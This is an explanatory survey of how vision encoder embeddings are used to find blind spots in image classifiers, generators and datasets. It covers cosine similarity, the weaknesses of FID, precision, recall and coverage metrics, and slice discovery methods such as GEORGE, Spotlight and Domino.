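# Using vision model representations to reveal blind spots in other models and datasets

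## What a blind spot is and how a second model can show it

In computer vision, a blind spot is a describable kind of image content that a model systematically mishandles or that a dataset systematically lacks. Examples include an image generator that keeps drawing hands with six fingers and a set of driving photographs with no snow. Blind spots are hard to find by looking through images, because datasets can contain millions of them and nobody knows in advance which property to look for. Researchers can instead use a second model, a pretrained vision network that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. They can then use these lists to find clusters of a classifier's errors, different images that another network confuses, or kinds of images that a generator doesn't produce.

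### Embeddings and the angle between them

A network that turns an image into a vector in this way is an encoder, and the vector is the image's embedding (many papers write "representation"). Embeddings are long: 768 numbers in the version of Meta's DINOv2 encoder that Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) took apart in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. Single coordinates seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers compare whole vectors, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

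cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

Suppose two invented encoders, A and B, each represent a photograph with two coordinates. Encoder A maps a photograph of a dog facing left to (1, 0.1) and one of a dog facing right to (1, 0.2). The cosine between these vectors is 0.995, an angle of less than six degrees, so a search by cosine in A's space would return the two photographs as near-duplicates. Encoder B maps the same photographs to (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.9), with a cosine of 0.41 and an angle of 66 degrees. Because B separates the photographs and A barely does, B can serve as the reference encoder for examining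 A.

A cosine of 0.995 does not prove that A has lost the dog's direction. A's second coordinate is still 0.1 for one dog and 0.2 for the other, and if that held for every dog, a classifier with a cut at 0.15 would separate left from right perfectly. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) makes this argument about CLIP, OpenAI's family of encoders trained on captioned images. Two images with opposite labels can be justifiably similar because they share enough other content, and the task is to find the direction in the space that carries the label. A disagreement between two cosines is therefore a good reason to test the model on those images, but not proof of a blind spot.

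Raw cosines also can't be compared directly across encoders, because a cosine of 0.8 can be ordinary in one space and unusually high in another. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) measured similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 among text prompts in CLIP's space, and similarly high ones among images. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's embeddings lie on thin shells centred away from the origin, which probably explains part of this, since shifting vectors away from the origin together raises the cosines between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 3 to every coordinate gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are the same distance apart but have a cosine of 0.96.

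### Why encoders keep different things

The information an encoder keeps depends largely on what its training rewarded. In the oldest method, a network learns to assign each photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 in the standard ImageNet collection, and researchers use the activations just before the final decision as the embedding. A left-facing and a right-facing spaniel have the same label, so the training does not reward the network for recording the direction. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) found that the embeddings of a label-trained network constrain an image's appearance much less than those of networks trained on images alone.

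CLIP replaces the list with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine sᵢⱼ between every image i and every text j. Training then raises the N cosines of the true pairs and lowers the other N² − N, by minimising

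L = −½ · meanᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

where τ is a learned scale. The first term asks which text belongs to image i, the second which image belongs to text i. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, each step contrasts the true pairs with more than a billion false ones. That makes for a rich signal, but only about things that people write in captions. If captions rarely mention which way a dog faces, its direction does little to lower L.

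In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to caption training. They argued that captions only approximate what is in an image and so limit what the encoder retains. They trained DINOv2 on 142 million images with no captions or labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image. Each turns its crop into a probability distribution over learned prototypes, and the student adjusts its weights to minimise −Σ pₜ log pₛ, the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution pₜ and its own pₛ. The teacher's weights are not trained directly but are a running average of the student's past weights. A second loss trains the student, with some patches of its input masked, to match the teacher's output for those patches. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presented a larger successor trained on more data.

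Models trained on images alone can lose information through the distortions applied to their training images. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) lists those applied to DINOv2's crops: random colour changes, conversion to greyscale, blurring, solarisation and horizontal mirroring. The student network must match the teacher despite these changes, which pushes it to ignore whatever they alter. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the choice of distortions defines what such a network learns. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger colour distortion left less colour information in the embedding and lowered accuracy on flowers and food, where colour matters.

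This training does not make embeddings fully invariant, though. *High Fidelity Visualization* found that embeddings from self-supervised networks still held information about object scale and background colour. Moutakanni and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between 16 distorted copies of the same image under the original training recipe. The average was 0.64 when every crop of an image received the same colour changes and mirroring during training, so that the network never had to ignore them. That gap is fairly small for a change that directly targeted invariance.

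*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests what captions alone contribute by training a CLIP encoder and an encoder of the older DINO type with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Across pictures that each showed a different letter or digit, the average cosine similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols more. DINO separated simple patterns such as grids and dots slightly more (0.478, against 0.497 for CLIP), but a difference of 0.019 between two spaces with different baselines is weak evidence. The image pairs on which the encoders disagreed most also suggest that CLIP follows object type and written text, while DINO follows colour and style. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits embeddings into simpler components and reports a similar contrast between CLIP and DINOv2.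 CLIP had one component for "accident" that responded to both news photographs and drawings, whereas DINOv2 spread such images over several components tied to their appearance.

CLIP and DINOv2 are a poor fit for encoders A and B in the dog example, because DINOv2 itself often confuses left with right. *Telling Left from Right* (Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) matched 100 cat photographs against templates in known poses, using the features that DINOv2 computes for small patches of an image. The method told front from back every time but left from right only 63.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same test with features from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reached 95.7%. DINOv2 does retain some of the distinction, and *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Semantic Left-Right Understanding of In-the-Wild Images* (Wang, 2026) reviews evidence that encoders of this sort carry left–right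 information in a noisy form. But a reference encoder can reveal only differences that its own training preserved. Two photographs of different dogs also differ in many ways besides direction, so a low cosine in the reference space does not by itself show which property caused it.

### Errors and absences

An error on one image is not a blind spot. Every classifier makes scattered mistakes, on a blurred photograph here and a wrong label there, and no description unites them. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) drew the line formally in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Given a classifier f and a set of labelled images D, a blind spot is a subset Ψ of D that a human-understandable concept unites and on which f performs much worse than on the rest:

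p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D ∖ Ψ)

where p is a performance measure such as recall. Both conditions matter. A random sample of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% and fails the first. The second needs all the images of the kind, including those the classifier gets right. If f is 90% accurate on zebras with people, a search that returns only the misclassified tenth makes the accuracy look like zero. *ESCAPE* (2023) gives "unknown unknowns" as another name for such systematic errors.

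Image generators need a different definition because their images can't be checked against a list of right answers. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) defines a blind spot as a concept that is present in the training data but missing or misrepresented in the generated images. Bird feeders are one example. Requiring the concept to be in the training data distinguishes a failure of the generator from a gap in the data. If no training image shows a bird feeder, the absence of feeders from the generated images is little evidence of how well the generator learned.

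Because a dataset makes no errors, its blind spots are gaps relative to another collection or to the situations in which people will use a model. These gaps can hide the other kinds of blind spot. Plumb and colleagues' definition requires Ψ to be a subset of D, so a test set without snow cannot expose a classifier that fails in snow.

### Three comparisons

To find a classifier's systematic errors, researchers embed every test image and mark the ones the classifier got wrong. An algorithm then looks for regions of the space where wrong answers are common, and a person inspects the images there to see what they share. Suppose a classifier fails on right-facing dogs. In encoder A's space, the failures lie very close to the successes, so an algorithm that groups images by cosine similarity finds nothing unusual, but in encoder B's space the failures form a separate group. In Plumb and colleagues'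 survey of such methods, several use the classifier's own internal representation as the space, while one, Domino, uses CLIP. An outside encoder has an advantage when the classifier fails because it has discarded the relevant property, since the classifier's own space may no longer separate the failures from the successes.

A researcher can compare two encoders on the same images without labels. The researcher computes the cosine similarity of each image pair under both encoders and keeps the pairs that one encoder embeds close together and the other embeds far apart. CLIP-blind pairs, for example, are pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically but a reference encoder separates. Liu and colleagues collected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in CLIP and below 0.5 in DINO. They also collected pairs with the reverse pattern, which show what DINO confuses.

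To find blind spots in a generator or dataset, we compare different sets of images using the same encoder. Suppose the real photographs are half left-facing and half right-facing dogs, and a generator produces only left-facing ones. In encoder A's space, the average real image is at (1, 0.15) and the average generated image is at (1, 0.1), a distance of 0.05. In encoder B's space, the averages are at (0.7, 0.45) and (1, 0), a distance of 0.54. Bohacek and colleagues gave each generator the captions of the real images, so that differences in content were less likely to come from the choice of prompts.

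### What an average conceals

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 200 show zebras with people. A classifier that is 40% accurate on those 200 and 95% accurate on the rest scores 93.9% overall. Another classifier that makes the same number of mistakes, scattered at random, also scores 93.9%. Raising the first classifier's accuracy on those 200 images to 95% would add only 1.1 points to its overall score, which an engineer could easily take for a minor improvement.

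Encoders with similar average accuracy can still differ widely on specific tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings from CLIP and another on embeddings from DINO. On ImageNet, CLIP scored 65.8% and DINO 66.4%, but on a benchmark for identifying car models, CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) likewise found that a CLIP-type model's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict how well it handled visual patterns such as orientation and counting.

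The usual summary for generators is a single distance between the real and the generated images, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance. Bohacek and colleagues consider such measures too coarse to identify missing concepts. In the dog example, a generator that produces only right-facing dogs has its average at (0.4, 0.9) in B's space, which is 0.54 from the real average. The generator with the opposite defect is equally far from the real average, so the distance alone can't identify which dogs are missing.

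## Measuring what image generators leave out, 2018 to 2023

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which was already the standard score for image generators when researchers began to ask what the generators leave out. The leading generators at the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. GANs were prone to mode dropping, which means producing convincing images of some kinds and few or none of others. A generator with this fault can still have a good FID, so researchers looked for measures that would expose it.

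### The Fréchet distance

To compute FID, a researcher typically passes 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose embeddings have 2,048 coordinates. The researcher then summarises each set of embeddings by its mean vector and its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to each set. The score is the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians:

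FD = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( S + S′ − 2(SS′)^½ )

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the real embeddings, m′ and S′ are those of the generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the second grows as the spreads differ. The formula works with any encoder, but only the version with Inception embeddings is FID.

With a single coordinate, the distance reduces to (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², where m and m′ are the means and s and s′ are the standard deviations. Suppose that 98% of the real images follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 2%, say the photographs with people in them, follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 5. The full set of real images then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.221. A generator that never produces people but matches the other images has a mean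 of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 0.1² + 0.221², or about 0.059. Another generator produces everything in the right proportions but shifts every image by 0.25, so it scores 0.25² = 0.0625. Lower is better, so the generator that leaves out people entirely gets a slightly better score than the one that includes them.

As with the left-facing and right-facing dogs, different faults can get the same score. A generator that leaves nothing out, but shifts everything by 0.242, would also score 0.059. A third generator could score zero by producing one broad bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the real images. It would place only 0.07% of its images above 4, compared with 1.7% of the real images.

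FID can also hide missing variety in real generators. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) compared four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN trained on faces. Two had almost the same FID, although one produced high-quality faces with limited variety and nearly all of the other's faces were poor. They also found that BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, missed much of the variety in photographs of lemons and broccoli, even though its FID for both classes was quite good. They attribute this to the classes varying little to begin with, which keeps the two Gaussians close even when the generator misses most of the variation.

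### Counting neighbours

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) replaced the single score with two. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of the real variety that the generator reproduces. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) illustrates the ideal case, in which a generator that drops a kind of image loses recall but keeps full precision, and one that invents a kind of image loses precision but keeps full recall.

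Kynkäänniemi and colleagues turned both quantities into nearest-neighbour counts. They drew a ball around each embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, so the balls are small where embeddings are dense and large where they are sparse. They used k = 3 and embeddings from VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) kept the balls but changed the counting to produce two more measures, density and coverage.

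| Measure | Balls drawn around | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Real images | Share of generated images that lie in at least one ball |
| Recall | Generated images | Share of real images that lie in at least one ball |
| Density | Real images | Average number of balls that a generated image lies in, divided by k |
| Coverage | Real images | Share of balls that contain at least one generated image |

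Precision and recall can both fail, as in this invented example with one coordinate and k = 2. The real images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the generated images lie at 6, 8, 13, 14 and 16. The real image at 10 is an outlier whose second-nearest real neighbour is 8 away, so its ball runs from 2 to 18 and contains every generated image, making precision 100%. The generated image at 6 has a ball of radius 7, which runs from −1 to 13 and contains every real image, so recall is also 100%. Yet no generated image lies inside the cluster that holds four of the five real images. Coverage is only 20%, because the outlier is the only real image whose ball contains a generated image. Density is 0.5, because each generated image lies in one real image's ball and k is 2.

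Naeem and colleagues tested how outliers among StyleGAN's images affect two measures of variety, recall and coverage. They separated the outliers, which were more distorted, from the ordinary images and then added the outliers back. Recall rose by more than 11% for celebrity faces and more than 15% for bedrooms, so worse images made the generator look more varied. Coverage rose by less than 2%.

They also checked what a perfect generator would score, by drawing the "real" and "generated" sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian. Precision was 0.68, recall 0.67, density 1.06 and coverage 0.97. The expected coverage can be calculated directly. A real image's ball contains no generated image exactly when its k nearest neighbours among all the other images, real and generated, are all real. With large sets of equal size, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so this happens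 with probability 1/2ᵏ. Expected coverage is therefore 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for the recommended k = 5, whatever the encoder or the kind of data. Recall has no such simple formula, so a recall of 0.67 is hard to interpret on its own.

In the test that most resembles a blind spot, Naeem and colleagues started with data in ten clusters and a generator that reproduced all of them. When they removed clusters from the generator's output one at a time, recall and coverage both fell. When they instead moved the output gradually from nine clusters into the tenth, coverage fell steadily, but recall didn't fall until the tenth cluster held 90% of the output. They saw the same pattern with handwritten digits as the share of zeros grew. This is probably because the few generated images left in a thinned-out cluster lie far apart, so the balls around them are large and still span the cluster. Coverage uses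 the balls around the real images, which don't grow when the generator produces fewer images in a cluster.

The newer measures have faults too. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable as the number of samples grows. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example in which outliers among the real images inflate density, and proposes revised versions of density and coverage.

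Like overall accuracy, recall and coverage change little when a problem affects only a rare group. If a generator drops 2% of the data, that can lower either measure by at most about two percentage points. Unlike the Fréchet distance, though, they mark each real image as covered or not, so a researcher can pull out the uncovered images and look for what they share. The measures don't group or name these images.

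### Naming the missing objects

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to name what GANs leave out. The network labels every pixel of an image with one of 336 object classes. They ran it on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images and compared the total area of each class. People, cars and fences took up too little area in images from a GAN trained on photographs of churches. Among GANs trained on bedrooms, the older WGAN-GP produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real totals for those objects but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

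They also put the areas into the Fréchet formula, using 336 named quantities instead of Inception's 2,048 unnamed ones. The distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. To check for sampling noise, they compared two random sets of 10,000 real bedroom images and found only small differences.

To see what a generator draws where a person should be, which the totals don't show, Bau and colleagues took real photographs with people in them and searched for the closest image that the generator could produce. Searching through the whole generator failed because it had too many layers, so they cut off the early layers and searched for an input to the later ones. The full generator can't produce any image that its later layers can't. The search could still miss an image that the later layers can produce, but it recovered 100 of the generator's own images almost perfectly.

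Large human figures and the parallel bars of fences were missing altogether from the reconstructions. The generator drew the scene as if nobody were there, rather than drawing distorted people. No single image from such a generator would look wrong, so the loss only shows up in a comparison with real images.

The method has two weaknesses. It can't detect that a property is missing if the property isn't among the 336 classes, such as the direction a dog faces. Bohacek and colleagues later replaced the fixed list with concepts learned from DINOv2's embeddings. The segmentation network can also mislabel bad images, as such a network seemed to do in *GAN Dissection* (2018) with distorted images from a WGAN-GP bedroom model. WGAN-GP may therefore have drawn some of the beds counted as missing, but too badly for the network to recognise.

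### What Inception responds to

Bau and colleagues changed the second model so that they could name what generators left out. Other researchers came to doubt the standard encoders, Inception and VGG-16, because both had learned from ImageNet's list of categories. Naeem and colleagues had already seen problems with data unlike ImageNet. For GAN-generated handwritten digits of high visual quality, density was 0.047 with embeddings from a trained VGG-16 and 0.491 with embeddings from a VGG-16 that had random weights and a smaller output.

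In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined which parts of an image affect FID. They computed the statistics for 49,999 generated faces, added one more face and traced which of its regions changed the score most. These regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception responds to objects that do have one, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. A generator can therefore improve its FID on faces by matching how often seat belts appear.

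To see how far this could go, they generated 250,000 candidate images with StyleGAN2 and gave each a weight. They adjusted the weights to minimise FID, then drew 50,000 images in proportion to them, leaving the generator unchanged. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on a collection of face photographs, and by 42% to 72% across five datasets. Improvements that large should have been obvious to the eye, but the selected images showed no clear gain in quality. Visible faults were about as common in images with high weights as in images with low weights.

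Fréchet distances computed with other encoders suggest that little had improved. On the same selected images, the distance fell by 17% to 42% with ResNet-50, which is also an ImageNet classifier. It fell by 6% to 17% with SwAV, which learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels, and by 4% to 11% with CLIP. The CLIP result is consistent with a small real improvement, but most of the drop in FID came from matching ImageNet categories.

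This experiment optimised FID on purpose, but the same distortion of the score can arise by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator builds on an ImageNet classifier. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at a similar FID, its faces had many more distortions and its CLIP-based distance was clearly worse. They still consider FID dependable for following a training run or comparing settings of the same generator. Comparing generators of different designs is riskier, since one design may reproduce ImageNet-like details better for reasons unrelated to image quality.

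### Human judges and the case for DINOv2

By 2023, diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, had become serious rivals to GANs. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the usual metrics were fair to both kinds of model. They computed 17 metrics on images from 41 generators trained on four datasets (small photographs of objects, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms) and compared nine encoders. Inception and ConvNeXt learned from category labels, while the other seven, including CLIP, DINOv2, SwAV and the masked autoencoder MAE, learned by self-supervised methods.

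The metrics were compared with the judgments of more than 1,000 paid participants. Each participant saw images from one generator mixed with an equal number of real ones and judged whether each was real or generated. They completed 40 practice trials and then 200 test trials, learning the right answer after each trial. A generator's score was the participants' error rate, which would be 50% if they could not tell its images from real photographs.

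Diffusion models had the highest error rates on three of the four datasets and were level with GANs on faces, yet FID often ranked them below GANs. With Inception embeddings, no common metric correlated strongly with human judgement except on the small photographs. For any given encoder, the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance that doesn't assume Gaussians produced essentially the same rankings. Switching the encoder to DINOv2 made the Fréchet distance agree much better with the human ranking, and diffusion models no longer ranked below GANs.

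CLIP and MAE also agreed with people far better than Inception did, so the human results alone don't single out DINOv2. Stein and colleagues chose it partly from maps of the image regions that influence the distance under each encoder. CLIP concentrated on a few main objects, which they attribute to captions that leave out texture and fine detail. MAE responded widely to textures and shapes but less to the main object. DINOv2 covered the whole scene while still picking out the important objects. Preferring that coverage is a judgement about what an encoder ought to respond to, and it matters here because generators can leave out background objects too. The correlations come from 8 to 13 generators per dataset, and Stein and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to medical or astronomical images.

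Stein and colleagues also tested whether FID ranks diffusion models lower than people do because the models produce good images with too little variety, a flaw human judges can't see. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. The score is 1 for n identical images and n for n images with nothing in common. Within ImageNet classes, most diffusion models came much closer to the variety of the training data than GigaGAN did, even though GigaGAN, a GAN, has a better FID, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the ranking.

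The human experiment shows which encoders track realism, but not which ones detect missing content, because nobody can see from a single image what a generator never draws. The study also tested DiT, a diffusion model with a setting called guidance, which makes images more realistic but less varied when turned up. With strong guidance, DiT's images fooled people more often but were less varied within each class, and its FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. Its DINOv2 distance also worsened but remained very good compared with other generators, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this distance reflects realism more than variety. The large rise in FID was arguably the more useful warning for someone looking for omissions.

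The Fréchet distance and coverage also don't detect copying, since a generator that reproduced its training images exactly would score well on both. Stein and colleagues found that most generators trained on the small photographs produced copies, but they found no conclusive evidence of pixel-for-pixel copying on the three larger datasets.

### Metrics and encoders in 2025 and 2026

FID is still in use despite these criticisms, but many papers now also report a DINOv2 distance. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (2025) uses a kernel distance on DINOv2 embeddings together with FID, precision and recall. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) does the same with a Fréchet distance on DINOv2. The two scores can be best at different settings of the same generator. In *Sprint* (2025), a guidance strength of 1.35 gave the best FID and 2.0 gave the best DINOv2 distance. Stronger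 guidance tends to reduce variety, so choosing the setting by the DINOv2 distance may make the generator leave out more.

FID scores on ImageNet have also saturated. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's validation images, which are real photographs held out from training. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, which would make their images closer to the training set than real photographs are, although people can still tell the generated images from real ones. Yang and colleagues then trained a generator directly on FID and reached 0.72. Training on the same distance computed with newer encoders produced better-looking images but a worse FID.

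They propose a ratio instead. For each of six encoders, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation images' distance from it, then average the results. A value of 1 would mean the generated images are as close to the training set as real held-out photographs are. Their best generator scored 1.89, so a clear gap remains by this measure.

*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses the same six-encoder average, with Inception, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and SigLIP2. It trains its generator on three of them and reports a separate average for the other three. This separation now matters because researchers build encoders into generators and their training. For example, *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes a generator that works in DINOv2's embedding space, so a DINOv2 distance would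 not be an independent test of it. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for gains that exploit a fixed encoder, and tries to prevent them by letting the training objective change as the generator learns.

Precision, recall, density and coverage also remain in use, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists the Vendi score among current measures of diversity. Researchers still have to interpret these measures together. In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026), a generator that had collapsed to a few kinds of image scored high on both precision and density with DINOv2 embeddings, because the images it produced lay close to real ones.

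## Grouping a classifier's errors in an embedding space, 2020 to 2025

A classifier that is 95% accurate on 10,000 test images makes 500 errors. Suppose that 200 of the images show night scenes and that the classifier gets only 60% of those right. The overall accuracy does not show this problem. Reading through the errors would not reveal it quickly either, because only 80 of them are night scenes and the rest are blurred photographs, wrong labels and ordinary confusions. Sorting the images by lighting would make it obvious, because night scenes make up 2% of the images but 16% of the errors. Slice discovery automatically searches for such groups, called slices, when nobody has recorded the lighting or knows that it matters.

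### The slice discovery problem

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) stated the problem formally. Let h be a trained classifier and D a set of images X with labels Y. A slice S equals 1 for images that have some recognisable property and 0 for the others, and slices may overlap. As in Plumb and colleagues' definition of a blind spot, h underperforms on S if it does much worse there than on the other images, meaning that a measure such as accuracy is lower by more than ε, the smallest gap that matters for the application. In the example, accuracy is 60% on night scenes and 95.7% on the other images, a gap of 35.7 percentage points.

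A slice discovery method receives h and D but not S. It returns several slicing functions ψ, each of which marks every image as inside or outside a group. The method succeeds if, for every slice S on which the classifier underperforms, at least one of these functions satisfies

P( S = 1 | ψ(X, Y) = 1 ) > β

With β = 0.8, for example, more than 80% of the images that ψ marks must be night scenes. This condition does not require the method to find a minimum share of the slice, so a function that marked ten night scenes and missed the other 190 would pass. Ten images may be enough for a person to recognise the property, but not to estimate the classifier's accuracy on night scenes.

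### Clustering the classifier's own features

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) presented GEORGE, a method for handling classes that contain unlabelled subclasses, in *No Subclass Left Behind*. For instance, a well-known model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much worse on patients without a chest drain. Drains are a common treatment for the condition, so detection matters most in patients without one.

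GEORGE trains a classifier in the usual way and uses its activations just before the final decision as embeddings. It compresses these to a few dimensions and clusters the images of each class separately. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, which frequently contain the rare subclasses that the classifier gets wrong. Sohoni and colleagues therefore split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out the spurious ones.

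They also gave a reason to expect the classifier's own features to work. A classifier's prediction is a fixed function of its features, so if two subclasses had the same distribution in feature space, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. Any gap in accuracy therefore means the distributions differ, and a larger gap requires a larger difference.

This argument shows that the features separate a failing subclass from a succeeding one to some degree, but not that they separate two failing subclasses from each other. Suppose a dog detector computes a single number and outputs "dog" when it is above zero. Ordinary dogs score around 2, while dogs at night and dogs in costumes both score around −1. Clustering by this number puts both kinds of failure in one group, and a person looking at the group may not see what its members share. A second encoder that records lighting and clothing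 could separate the two.

In its second stage, GEORGE trains a new classifier to minimise the loss on the worst cluster instead of the average loss. On four image classification tasks, this reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average. Training with the true subclass labels instead of the clusters reduced it by 51%. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from a separately pretrained network, the results improved substantially and in some cases nearly matched those with the true labels.

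Better clusters can't fix every failing subclass. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that a classifier does poorly on because they are rare from subclasses that resemble another class. Giving rare subclasses more weight during training can help, but resemblance to another class sets a minimum error rate for any classifier.

### Searching for the worst region

In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) searched directly for a region where the classifier's loss is high, instead of dividing the whole space into clusters. They also used the classifier's last hidden layer. The method places a soft-edged ball in that space, with its centre at μ, and gives each image a weight that depends on its embedding xᵢ:

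kᵢ = max( 1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0 )

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge, and a larger τ makes the ball smaller. An optimiser adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average of the losses ℓᵢ,

Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

where S here is a minimum size. Without this constraint, the ball could shrink onto the single worst image. To find further groups, the method lowers the losses of the images that it has already covered and searches again.

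d'Eon and colleagues tried minimum sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights had no visible theme and the largest took in too much, so they chose 2% for images. This choice limits what the method can isolate. With 10,000 images, the weights must add up to at least 200, and no image can have a weight above 1. A slice of 50 images could therefore supply at most a quarter of the total weight, and other images would supply the rest.

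The spotlight method was tested on a classifier that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces. The first five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. The method had no access to labels for age or race, and there were no labels for pose or shadow. The images with the highest individual losses were an unstructured mixture of blurred, badly lit and badly framed faces. When another method, GEORGE, was applied to the same classifier, the images within each of its three worst clusters had little in common beyond their labels.

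A test on Amazon product reviews shows more clearly why a list of the worst errors is not enough. The reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint with a five-star rating. One spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the English-trained model consistently classified as negative. These examples are encouraging, but the evidence consists of people looking at groups and naming a theme. d'Eon and colleagues report more ambiguous results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset.

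### Moving the search into CLIP's space

Domino replaces the classifier's own features with CLIP embeddings and describes the slices in words. It fits a mixture model, which treats the test set as a blend of slices. Each slice has a Gaussian distribution of embeddings, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. The fitting algorithm maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

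where zᵢ is the CLIP embedding of image i, yᵢ its label, ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction and j runs over the slices. An image belongs to a slice to the extent that its content, label and prediction all fit. This favours groups with one type of error, such as dogs that the classifier calls cats. Spotlight works only with the loss, which can be the same for a dog called a cat and a cat called a dog.

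The exponent γ controls how much the errors matter compared with the content. Suppose the classifier calls a dog a cat, a prediction with a probability of 0.8 in slice A and 0.1 in slice B. The prediction favours A by a factor of 8. Domino usually compresses embeddings to 128 coordinates, and small differences across so many coordinates can easily outweigh that factor. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 8¹⁰, or about a billion. They had found that simply adding the loss to the embedding as another coordinate often failed, probably because the other coordinates outweighed it.

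Domino fits 25 slices and keeps those in which the predictions differ most from the labels. To describe a slice, it averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of misclassified dog images would tend to be "dog". CLIP's text encoder embeds thousands of candidate phrases, and Domino returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the resulting vector.

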